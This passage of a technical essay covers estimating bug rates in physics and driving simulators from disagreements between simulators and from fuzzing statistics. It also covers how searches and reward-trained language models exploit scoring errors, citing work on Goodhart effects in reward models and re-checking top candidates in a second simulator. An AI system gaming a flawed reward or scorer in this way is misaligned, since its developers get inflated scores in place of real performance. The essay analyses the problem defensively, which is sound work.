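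The formula gives nearly the same estimate as a majority vote. When three simulators give pass-or-fail verdicts and don't all agree, exactly one differs from the other two. Simulator 1 is the one that differs on a fraction (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃)/2 of inputs, or 1.03% in this example. This is slightly above 1% because the other two are sometimes both wrong, and the exact formula corrects for that. Both calculations rely on the majority usually being right.

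Estimating a low rate takes many runs. In 1,000 runs, simulator 1 would be outvoted about ten times, give or take six. To estimate its error rate to within 0.2 percentage points, a tester needs roughly 10,000 runs in each of the three simulators.

Without independence, there are more unknowns than equations. Three simulators have seven unknown error rates: one for each simulator, one for each pair being wrong together, and one for all three being wrong together. Platanios and colleagues count four agreement equations, and for pass-or-fail verdicts the fourth follows from the other three. From the infinitely many solutions, they choose the one in which the errors are as close to independent as possible. On two real data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. That's useful for a classifier that is wrong a fifth of the time, but much too coarse for a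 simulator with a bug rate of 1%.

### Missed failures and false alarms

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general agreement equations but calls their application to three independent classifiers flawed and logically inconsistent. It notes that an agreement rate reduces all the possible combinations of decisions to one number. Three simulators can produce eight combinations of verdicts, and a tester who records only whether they agree discards each simulator's verdict.

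This matters because simulators are often worse at one kind of verdict than the other. Suppose the car really fails in 5% of scenarios, and each of two simulators misses a fifth of those failures but never raises a false alarm. Each has an error rate of 1%. Even if they miss failures independently, all their errors fall within the same 5% of scenarios, so both are wrong in 0.2% of scenarios, not the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent across all scenarios. They disagree in 1.6%, from which the formula for independent errors gives a bug rate of 0.81%, about a fifth too low.

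Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades, since doctors often have two imperfect tests for a disease and no certain way of telling who has it. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests are enough if both are applied to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. In terms of simulators, the disease is a real failure and the populations are two sets of roads, one gentle and one with sharp bends. For each set:

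share that fails in both simulators = p·s₁·s₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂

Here p is the share of roads on which the car really fails, s is the share of real failures that a simulator reports, and f is the share of safe roads on which it raises a false alarm. Similar equations give the shares of roads that fail only in simulator 1, only in simulator 2 or in neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so each set of roads gives three independent numbers. Two sets give six, which equals the number of unknowns: p for each set, and s and f for each simulator.

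Suppose simulator 1 reports 90% of real failures and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its bug rate is then 3.7% on sharp roads, where the car fails 30% of the time, and 1.2% on gentle roads, where the car fails 2% of the time. The method can recover both figures from verdicts alone.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than the other, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests err independently given an animal's true disease status. The second assumption is doubtful for simulators. For example, CARLA's collision sensor seems to miss glancing collisions more often than direct ones. Independence can also fail. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* adds a correction for two livestock tests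 whose errors may be related because they measure the same biological process.

When there are many judges, a common approach builds on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for doctors who disagreed about patients. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes a version for classifiers. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict. It calculates how often each judge departs from that guess in each direction, uses those error rates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. This version also assumes that the judges are independent.

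All these methods need large samples when errors are rare. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, about a test for tuberculosis in cattle, recommends a small pilot study with the best available reference test, followed by a larger study without one. A simulator tester could similarly check some runs against physical measurements before comparing thousands of verdicts.

### When the outputs are numbers

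Comparing the simulators' numerical outputs can reveal some errors that comparing their pass/fail verdicts hides. If two simulators both give the wrong verdict on a test, their verdicts must match, but their numbers usually differ. For example, suppose a real car would have hit a cyclist, but one simulator puts the car 1 metre away from the cyclist and the other puts it 3 metres away. Both wrongly report a pass, but their distances differ by 2 metres.

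The drawback is that the comparison also picks up routine inaccuracy. If two outputs differ by more than δ, at least one of them is off by more than δ/2. The share of inputs with such a discrepancy is therefore a lower limit on the sum of the two bug rates, counting any error above δ/2 as a bug. As with verdicts, close agreement sets no upper limit, since both outputs can be off by the same amount.

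If three simulators have independent errors, a tester can calculate the variance of each one's error from their pairwise differences, using a comparison much like the majority vote. If V₁₂ is the variance of the difference between simulators 1 and 2, the variance of simulator 1's error is (V₁₂ + V₁₃ − V₂₃)/2. This variance doesn't determine the bug rate. If errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, an error of 10 metres on one input in 10,000 produces the same variance as an error of 10 centimetres on every input. To estimate the rate, a tester has to look at the distribution of the differences, especially its tail.

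The branch of statistics that deals with tails is extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a flood that comes once a century. Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to differential fuzzing. They keep only the differences above a high threshold and fit a standard formula to the amounts by which they exceed it:

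share of excesses up to t = 1 − (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rare. The differences have a maximum if ξ is negative, but if it is positive, very large differences remain fairly likely and no useful guarantee may be possible. The researchers use the fitted curve to estimate the largest difference to expect over a given number of further inputs.

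Baez and colleagues tested the method on Java programs that may leak secrets through their running time. In one example, a password check, 3,226 inputs had produced differences of up to 69 instructions. The model predicted a maximum of 73 over the next 20,000 inputs, with an interval from 48 to 99, and the fuzzer found 96. The prediction for the next 1,000 inputs was worse. Its interval ended at 50, below the 69 already in the training data, and the fuzzer found 84. In their overall results, they report no underestimates, but overestimates of 33% to 207%.

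Extrapolation may be harder for simulators. The method assumes that the largest differences seen so far come from the same tail as those still to come, but fitting the tail of the ordinary differences (Huber's F) reveals little about the differences caused by bugs (Huber's G). For example, before a can first flew out of a basket in PhysX, the ordinary differences between contact solvers would not have predicted a jump to 22 metres per second.

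### Bugs that nobody has found yet

A disagreement rate combines all the errors that make two simulators differ. Estimating the number of separate bugs requires a list of the bugs found so far and how often each one appeared.

The simplest method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Suppose one testing method finds 30 bugs in a simulator, another finds 20, and 12 bugs are on both lists. The second method has found 12 of the 30 bugs known from the first, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the bugs, its 20 bugs imply a total of 50:

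total = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different bugs, so about 12 are on neither list. With such small numbers, sampling error alone is about six bugs either way.

The larger problem is that some bugs are easier to find than others. Suppose a simulator has 12 obvious bugs that both methods find and 300 obscure ones. One method also finds 18 of the obscure bugs, and the other finds 8. The expected overlap among the obscure bugs is 18 × 8 / 300, or about half a bug, so the lists would again have 30 and 20 bugs, with about 12 in common. The formula gives a total of 50, but the true total is 312. The estimate can also be too high if the methods look for different things. PhyFu's forward and backward tests can find bugs in separate parts of an engine, so a small overlap between their lists would make the estimated total far too high.

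Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed another approach while breaking German naval codes. They wanted to know the chance that the next message would use a key they had never seen. Their estimate is remarkably simple:

chance that the next observation is new = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. Types seen only once are rare, so their frequency roughly indicates how much probability belongs to types too rare to have appeared at all. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests this on 2,000 simulated messages, in which 802 keys appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next message uses a new key is 802 / 2,000, or 40.1%. In a further 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

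For a simulator, suppose a tester runs 100,000 random scenarios from the distribution of interest and finds 150 faulty runs. Debugging traces them to six bugs, three of which occurred once and one twice. The bug rate is 0.15%. The chance that the next run reveals a new bug is about 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%, which is roughly the bug rate that would remain if the developers fixed all six without introducing new ones. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, also gives a formula for the total number of types, in which f₂ is the number seen exactly twice:

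total = types seen + f₁² / (2·f₂)

With the same figures, it gives 6 + 9/2 = 10.5 bugs. Several bugs could therefore remain, though they would spoil only a tiny share of runs. Böhme points out that the estimate covers only bugs the oracle can detect.

Many campaigns find no bugs to count. Böhme (2018) suggested counting the program's behaviours instead, such as the paths it takes through the code. The paper calls this approach *STADS* ("software testing as species discovery"), and any behaviour can be treated as a species. If the next input has a one-in-a-million chance of doing anything new, it has at most that chance of triggering a new bug, provided the bug itself counts as new behaviour.

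That condition is a serious limitation for simulators. When a fast ball tunnels through a wall, the program executes the same lines as when a ball never comes near the wall. A wrong mass or gravity constant also uses the same code as the right one. A fuzzer can therefore run out of new code to reach while such errors remain. A tester could define species instead by physical behaviour, such as the number of simultaneous contacts and the range of speeds, but would need categories fine enough to separate a fault from the correct behaviour around it.

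### Fuzzers that change as they learn

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. Modern fuzzers violate this assumption by design. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new and mutates them further. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign, an effect researchers call adaptive bias.

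Suppose a fuzzer runs a million inputs with slow collisions and then starts generating fast ones. Its next 1,000 inputs reveal five new types of behaviour, each seen only once. If every earlier type has been seen more than once, Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next input reveals a new type as 5 / 1,001,000, or about 0.0005%. The fuzzer is now finding new types at a rate of about 0.5%, a thousand times the estimate, because the first million inputs don't represent the ones it now generates.

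In his original study, Böhme ran the greybox fuzzer AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate despite the bias. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk, so an engineer who trusted them might stop fuzzing orders of magnitude too early. They proposed new estimators to correct for the bias, including Reset, which counts only behaviour seen since the fuzzer last added inputs to its collection, and Mean Local, which makes a separate estimate for each stored input and averages them.

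Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested these estimators and addressed the problem that one run of a program covers many pieces of code at once, so f₁/n can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. In their illustration, the first run covers 23 pieces, each seen once, so f₁/n is 23. After 99 runs it has fallen to 0.04, but the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program, covers about a thousand new pieces and raises it to 10.21.

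Their remedy is to count runs instead of pieces of code:

chance that the next run does something new = runs that contain at least one piece seen only once / n

In the illustration, the estimate moves from 0.02 to 0.03 at the hundredth run. In unguided fuzzing of eight real programs, the new estimator's median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. But both estimators were far too high as estimates of the probability of finding a bug, which is what most testers care about. On four programs with known crashes, the new estimator gave roughly 40 to 350 times the measured probability, and Good-Turing gave 125 to 3,600 times. Most code that a fuzzer reaches for the first time works correctly, so the probability of reaching new code is a loose upper bound on the probability of finding a bug.

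Errors were even larger with guided fuzzing. Reset's estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program and about 2,600 times too low on average. Mean Local's estimates were about 70 times too high on average, which the new method reduced to about 33 times. An engineer could use Mean Local as a safe upper limit, but neither estimator is accurate enough to give the bug rate itself.

Two more papers describe planned evaluations but give no results yet. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test twelve estimators of the total amount of reachable code on generated programs where the true amount is known. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues), a protocol for a workshop in February 2026, describes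 a plan to test a proposed rule for when to stop fuzzing, which is to stop when the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice.

The stopping rule works well when all types are equally common. With 1,000 such types, the number seen once equals the number seen twice when each type has appeared about twice on average. At that point, about 271 types have appeared once, 271 twice and 135 not at all, so the number seen once is a safe upper limit on the number unseen. But if the program also has 1,000 behaviours that each occur once in a billion runs, the two counts are equal at the same point, while about 1,135 types remain unseen. Rare simulator errors may well be more like the second case.

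Researchers who only want to compare fuzzers don't need to know the total number of bugs. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) measures each fuzzer against all the bugs that any of them found. Bugs that they all missed bias every fuzzer's result in the same way, so the ranking can still be fair, but this method doesn't estimate how many bugs remain.

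### Wrong verdicts on real robot policies

One recent audit comes close to directly measuring a bug rate. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the success checkers of three simulated robot benchmarks. A success checker is a short program that reads the state of the simulation and tests whether the robot has done its task. In one task, the robot is supposed to shake a bottle, but the checker reports success as soon as the bottle is 3 centimetres off the table.

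Their tool, SimAudit, uses a language model to read the instruction and the checker's code and look for situations in which the two would disagree. It proposed 568 such situations for 142 tasks. It then built each one in the simulator and ran the original checker, which gave the predicted verdict in 183 cases. A second model, which was given pictures of the scene but not the code, rejected about two-thirds of these, often because the scene could exist only if someone teleported an object into place. Removing duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks. The checker accepted a failure in 40 of the defects and rejected a success in the other 21. Two people looked at each defect and confirmed all 61. They also examined 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects.

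A list of defects doesn't give a rate, because robots may seldom get into the situations that expose them. Song and colleagues therefore repaired the checkers and scored the same runs of published policies with both versions. On RoboTwin 2.0 they did this for all 50 tasks:

| Policy | Original success rate | Repaired success rate | Verdicts changed | Share of original successes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
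| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% | 10.2% |

The figure for LingBot-VA is rough because it rests on only eight changed verdicts. On the other two benchmarks, the researchers re-scored only tasks with a known defect, so the results overstate the rate for each benchmark as a whole. Up to 6.1% of verdicts changed on RoboCasa365, and up to 9.1% (ten of 110 episodes) changed on RoboDojo.

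The changed verdicts on RoboTwin came from 4 to 19 of the 50 tasks, depending on the policy. Nearly half of these verdicts involved pressing something, such as a bell or a stapler, without touching it, because the checker accepts a contact that the simulator reports across an air gap of up to 2 centimetres. On the bell task, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% and π0.5 lost all its successes, while LingBot-VA kept all of its own. The checker's error rate on this task was therefore at least 75% for X-VLA and zero for LingBot-VA.

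The last column of the table matters most for selecting successful runs. About one in ten of π0.5's successes was false, although only about one in eighteen of its verdicts changed. A weaker policy has fewer real successes, so the same number of false ones makes up a larger share of its total. The ranking of the policies didn't change on any benchmark, so the errors did limited harm to comparisons between policies with very different success rates.

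The share of changed verdicts is a disagreement rate between the old checker and the repaired one. It omits defects that SimAudit didn't find. It also omits any error in the physics, because both checkers use the same simulation. Zhou and colleagues found contact artifacts in 3.9% of LingBot-VA's episodes on the same benchmark, which is similar to the 3.1% of verdicts that changed here. The two figures can't simply be added, because an artifact doesn't always alter the outcome and one episode can contain both problems.

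### One simulator, three rates

The bell task shows that a policy's behaviour determines which errors it runs into. The same is true of fuzzers and optimisers. Suppose a driving simulator is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary scenarios but on half of the scenarios of some unusual kind, such as glancing contact at high speed.

| Who chooses the inputs | How | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark | One scenario in 1,000 is strange | 0.15% |
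| A fuzzer | Half of the scenarios are strange | 25% |
| An optimiser | Takes the best-scoring of 1,000 benchmark runs | 53% |

The optimiser's figure assumes that half of the errors raise the score and that any such error beats every honest score. If q is the share of runs with a favourable error and N the number of runs, the chance that the winner has one is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at 0.075%, this is 53% for N = 1,000 runs and over 99.9% for 10,000. All three rows use the same simulator.

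A tester can convert the fuzzer's rate into the benchmark's rate by weighting each kind of scenario by how common it is in the benchmark, but the fuzzer's data may be poorly suited to this. If the fuzzer runs 500 ordinary scenarios and finds no errors, the true rate among ordinary scenarios could still be as high as 0.6%, which is four times the benchmark rate the tester is trying to estimate. The conversion also requires knowing how likely the fuzzer was to generate each scenario, which keeps changing if the fuzzer is guided.

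No such conversion gives the optimiser's rate in advance, because the inputs an optimiser reaches depend on the errors it finds along the way. The tester would have to know those errors to know the distribution of inputs.

### What a full estimate would take

No published study seems to have carried out the whole estimate for a physics or driving simulator. That would mean drawing a random sample from a stated input distribution, getting verdicts from three separately written simulators, estimating an error rate for each, and estimating how many bugs remain unseen. The parts exist separately. MultiSim, for instance, ran the same roads in BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, but a search had selected many of those roads because the car failed on them, so the disagreement rates reflect that selection. Song and colleagues scored policies under a benchmark's ordinary conditions, but in only one engine.

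The most useful addition would be to check some of the agreements as well as the disagreements. Suppose two simulators agree on 9,800 of 10,000 random scenarios. The tester investigates the 200 disagreements and finds that simulator 1 was wrong in 80 of them, or 0.8% of all scenarios. The tester then checks 300 randomly chosen agreements against physical tests. If both simulators are right in all 300, then b, the share of scenarios in which they give the same wrong verdict, is probably below 1%, and simulator 1's bug rate is between 0.8% and about 1.8%. Lowering the bound on b to 0.1% would take about 3,000 physical tests, which is why testers are tempted to assume that the simulators' errors are independent instead.

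## Re-checking the top-ranked candidates in a second simulator

A bug rate of 0.1%, or one wrong score per 1,000 candidates, offers little protection to an engineer who scores 1,000 candidates and keeps only the best. If errors lift 0.1% of candidates above every correctly scored one, the selection formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − q)^N, gives a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that the winner is one of them. The chance is 1% for ten candidates, 9.5% for 100 and over 99.99% for 10,000.

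The calculation assumes that each candidate is an independent draw. If the 1,000 candidates are minor variations on ten plans, and an error affects either every variation of a plan or none, there are effectively only ten draws and the probability falls to 1%. Reinforcement learning can raise the probability, because the share of candidates with a favourable error can grow during training.

The calculation also assumes a large bonus, meaning the number of points that the error adds. Take plans whose true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier example of 10,000 plans. The best of 1,000 such plans is worth about 82. If 0.1% of them get a bonus and the simulator scores the rest exactly, the bonus affects the outcome as follows:

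| Size of the bonus | Chance that the winner has one |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 2% |
| 20 points | 11% |
| 30 points | 33% |
| 40 points | 53% |
| 50 points | 61% |
| 60 points | 63% |

A longer search makes up for a small bonus. With a million plans, even a 20-point bonus wins more than 80% of the time.

Without its bonus, an exploiting plan is usually ordinary and worth about 50. When the bonus is 60 points, the winner is therefore worth about 62 on average (0.37 × 82 + 0.63 × 50), compared with 82 in a simulator without bugs. The bonuses raise the average score across all plans by only 0.06 points.

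A 60-point bonus on 0.1% of plans gives the errors a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If every score instead had a normally distributed error with that standard deviation, the winner would be worth only about 0.6 points less than the plan chosen using perfect scores.

### The optimizer's curse

Ordinary noise still makes the winner's score too high, because a candidate is more likely to come first if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and measured it as expected disappointment, the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value. If three alternatives are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best alternative gets the highest estimate 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54.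 The original paper incorrectly gave 0.22 for the second case, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, attributed to an error in their simulation model.

The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the average. If the true values have a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has one of 5, each score should keep 100/(100 + 25), or 80%, of its distance from the average. A winning score of 86 then becomes 79. This corrects the expected value but doesn't change which candidate wins, because every score shrinks by the same factor.

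An engineer who knows roughly what the bugs do can learn more from the score. A score of 110 would be six standard deviations above the average, so it almost certainly contains an error. Smaller bonuses are harder to recognise. If 0.1% of plans have a 35-point bonus, a plan that scores 85 has about a 31% chance of being one of them, so the engineer needs other evidence to decide whether it is.

### Heavy-tailed errors

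Several papers ask how far selection can go before the winner's score means nothing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied language models trained to get high scores from a reward model, a program that rates their answers. Part of their analysis applies to any score that is the sum of a true value V and an error X. They keep only candidates that score above a threshold t, then raise t:

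- If X is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls back to that of unselected ones.
- If X has a very light tail, like a Gaussian, and V has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

This is because an extreme total usually comes from whichever part more easily takes extreme values. Both results require the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed.

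The bonus is never more than 60 points, so the more reassuring result applies in principle. At a high enough threshold, even a plan with the bonus has to be very good to qualify. But the best of 1,000 plans usually scores about 110, which isn't high enough, because an average plan with the bonus can reach it.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analysed searches of limited size. They compare two scoring systems that differ only in the top share δ of scores, and prove that the expected true value of the best of N candidates can differ by at most

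(range of true values) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

This bound contains the same expression as the selection formula. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores can cause a loss of at most 1% of the range in a search over ten candidates, but up to 63% in a search over 1,000. A small trial search therefore can't rule out such a fault. In one of their synthetic tests with heavy-tailed error, the winner's true value was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory implies that it eventually falls.

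Gui and colleagues also found a case in which Gaussian noise is harmful. If the noise is larger for bad candidates than for good ones, the highest scores eventually go to bad candidates, because only they have large enough errors. In their synthetic version, selecting the highest score ended up worse than picking at random. Simulator errors may well follow this pattern, since a policy that stumbles and collides produces many more contacts that are difficult to simulate than one that walks smoothly.

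*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) assumes that the error is independent of the true value. It shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, the two are negatively related among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example in which the true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. An engineer therefore needs to know which candidates have large errors as well as how common those errors are.

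*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic answer. It shows that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores, the winner's expected score grows no faster than a power of log N, and concludes that picking the best of N avoids severe catastrophic behaviour. But the bound limits only the score, not the true value. In the 60-point example, the winning score stays near 110 while the plan is worth 50.

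Measurements on real scores suggest that the problem is concentrated in certain tasks. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task. In six, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, the top-ranked answer was most often correct when chosen from two candidates, and was correct 5.9 percentage points less often when chosen from 32. Stopping the search earlier recovered most of these losses, but choosing when to stop required knowing the correct answers for part of the data.

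### The re-check step by step

A re-check runs only the shortlisted candidates in a second simulator that was not used to select them. This takes much less compute than running the whole search twice.

1. **Freeze the shortlist.** Save the top candidates, their scores and full recordings of their runs. Write down what will count as a pass before running anything in the second simulator.
2. **Test the set-up.** Match the starting states, masses, friction and motor limits. Then run a candidate that people already trust, to find out whether a sound candidate can pass.
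3. **Run the shortlist.** Run each candidate several times, so that flakiness doesn't decide the result.
4. **Compare scores and intermediate quantities.** These include speeds, contact forces, energy and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
5. **Decide.** Reject, investigate or accept each candidate.

The shortlist must be long enough to include a sound candidate. With 1,000 candidates and a favourable-error rate of 0.1%, there is one exploiting candidate on average, and the chance of five or more is only 0.4%, so a shortlist of five is usually enough. With 10,000 candidates, there are ten exploiting candidates on average, and a shortlist of about twenty is needed for the same assurance.

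The pass mark should allow for the optimizer's curse. In the example above, if the original simulator's noise has a standard deviation of 5, the best of 1,000 sound plans scores about 7 points too high on average. A rule that fails any plan whose score drops by 5 points would therefore reject many sound plans.

The tester should also treat plans and policies differently. A policy can react to what happens in the second simulator, so the tester should let it choose its actions again there. A plan is a fixed list of actions, and a small difference in friction between the simulators can gradually carry it off course. If the plan is meant to be used with a controller that corrects this drift, the tester should include the controller in both runs.

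The tester can use intermediate quantities to see where a score came from. Suppose a robot earns points for distance and covers 12 metres in the original simulator but only 4 in the second. If it moved 8 of the 12 metres within a tenth of a second of one foot touching the ground, the tester should look at the contact code. If it was faster than in the second simulator at every step, a difference in friction is a more likely cause.

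| Score in the second simulator | Intermediate quantities | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Holds up | Similar | Accept |
| Holds up | Clearly different | Investigate: the candidate may succeed for a different reason in each simulator |
| Collapses | Separate at one event, where the original score jumps | Reject, and look for a bug at that event |
| Collapses | Drift apart gradually | Investigate: the candidate may be sound but fragile |

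The engineer should then take the passing candidate that ranked highest in the original order. Choosing the one with the best score in the second simulator would select a second time, now favouring candidates that benefit from that simulator's errors.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose sound candidates pass the re-check 95% of the time and exploiting ones 1% of the time. An engineer who repeats the search over 1,000 candidates 1,000 times gets about 632 exploiting winners and 368 sound ones. About 6 of the exploiting winners pass, and about 350 of the sound ones do. The share of passing winners that still exploit an error is

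0.632 × 0.01 / (0.632 × 0.01 + 0.368 × 0.95) = 1.8%

The re-check reduces the probability from 63% to 1.8%. It also rejects 64% of the winners, so the engineer needs the rest of the shortlist.

The calculation changes slightly if the engineer works down the shortlist until a candidate passes. Exploiting candidates rank at the top, so the engineer accepts one if any of them passes. The probability that a candidate both exploits an error and passes is 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001%, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is 1%. The re-check therefore has the same effect as reducing the bug rate a hundredfold, and searching a hundred times as many candidates cancels that effect. The chance rises to 9.5% for 10,000 candidates and returns to 63% for 100,000.

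A tester can estimate the 95% pass rate by running trusted candidates in the second simulator. The 1% pass rate is harder to estimate because the tester needs a collection of candidates known to exploit errors. If none of 50 such candidates passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 6%, which would raise the 1.8% to almost 10%. The collection also can't include candidates that exploit errors nobody has found. The pass rate will be higher if the two simulators share code or assumptions.

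### Sound candidates that fail

A sound candidate may fail the re-check because it depends on details that differ between the simulators. In the grasping test by MuJoCo's developers, for example, a good grasp could have failed a re-check at a time step of 1 millisecond.

A false rejection often does little harm. In the example with 1,000 plans, the best sound plan is worth about 82 and the next about 79, so rejecting the best one loses about 3 points, whereas accepting an exploiting plan loses 32 on average. A strict re-check makes sense when the shortlist contains many plans of similar quality, but much less so when only one candidate in the whole search does the task at all.

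Giving failed candidates another chance weakens the test. Suppose a fragile but sound candidate passes 60% of runs and an exploiting one passes 1%. With a single run, 2.8% of the winners that pass are exploiting. If the tester allows five independent runs and accepts any candidate that passes at least once, sound candidates pass 99% of the time and exploiting ones 4.9%. Exploiting candidates then make up 7.8% of the winners that pass. Adjusting a candidate until it passes is worse, because it amounts to searching in the second simulator.

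A better way to identify a fragile candidate is to run it again in the original simulator with small changes, such as halving the time step or changing friction by a few per cent. If the score disappears when the time step is halved, it probably depended on a numerical error. A steady decline as friction changes suggests a real sensitivity to friction. That candidate may still deserve rejection if it works at only one value, since the friction of a real floor also varies.

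### How a second simulator wears out

Each exploiting candidate that fails the re-check is a reason to trust the second simulator, but each new re-check is another chance for one to pass. If exploiting candidates pass 1% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If about one in 1,000 candidates is exploiting, a team that searches 1,000 a week and re-checks every exploiting one would reach 100 re-checks in about two years.

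The calculation assumes that nobody uses the failures to change the search. In practice, an engineer may see that a gait failed because the robot slipped in the second simulator, add a penalty for slipping, and resume the search. After several rounds, the second simulator is no longer independent of the selection, because the search has favoured candidates that pass in both simulators, including any that exploit errors in the second.

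Machine learning has the same problem with holdout data, which developers keep aside to test a finished model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the test is valid when the model doesn't depend on the holdout data, but developers often use each result to decide what to try next. One of the paper's bounds uses the number of bits, k, needed to record the earlier answers. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of those answers, so if a test misleads with probability β for any one sequence, the overall probability is at most 2^k × β. With β = 1% and pass-or-fail answers, which take one bit each, the bound is 8% after three answers. After seven it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

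Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method slows the holdout set's loss of reliability with reuse. It compares a result on the training data with the result on the holdout data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. Otherwise, the developer gets the holdout result with carefully chosen noise added. The number of questions the method can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often.

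That guarantee doesn't carry over to simulators. The error in a holdout set comes from random sampling, so a larger set is more reliable. A simulator bug is the same in every run, so averaging over more runs won't remove it. The advice to limit feedback still makes sense, though. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method for AI agents that reuse a benchmark to judge changes to themselves. The method reveals only whether each change is accepted, and it divides the permitted error among all possible histories of decisions.

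Richer feedback is more useful for diagnosis, but it makes a re-check unreliable after fewer uses. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses leaderboards that track the best result so far on several criteria, under any weighting the user requests. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If the number of criteria also grows, even logarithmically, the required size rises to the order of √k. This is an argument for showing the re-check's contact forces and speeds to the people who repair the simulator, but giving the search at most a pass or a fail.

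Reuse often does less damage than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a 2019 study that found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could see a public ranking while they worked, and a separate test set decided the final ranking. Reuse may do more damage in an automated search, which can try far more candidates than a human team and isn't guided toward sensible ones.

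When a candidate fails the re-check, fixing the original simulator is usually better than penalising the behaviour that failed. If the tester traces the failure to a bug, corrects it according to the engine's documentation and repeats the search, this removes the error and gives the search little information about the second simulator. A team can also keep a third simulator or a physical test unused until the final decision.

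### A robot that almost never fell in imagination

Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator, finished in November 2026, shows what a re-check can reveal. The simulator is the neural network described earlier, and a policy trains on the motion it predicts, called "imagined" motion. Singh rebuilt the network from published code and trained three versions on recordings of the robot walking in another simulator. All three were accurate on recordings not used in training.

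Before re-checking any new policy in his MuJoCo model of the robot, Singh tested a trusted walking policy released by the network's original developers. It fell in only 1 of 80 episodes, so its true fall rate there is probably below 7%, allowing for sampling error. If a new policy fell much more often, Singh could not simply attribute the falls to the MuJoCo model.

The policies trained in the three rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes, but in at most 0.2% of their 512 imagined episodes. Their imagined returns, the total rewards they collected, were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the developers' released network had a lower imagined return, 2.07, but fell in only 10% of the MuJoCo episodes. An engineer who chose by imagined return would have picked one of the three that fell in every MuJoCo episode. The returns aren't fully comparable, though, because the released network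 subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and the rebuilt simulators don't.

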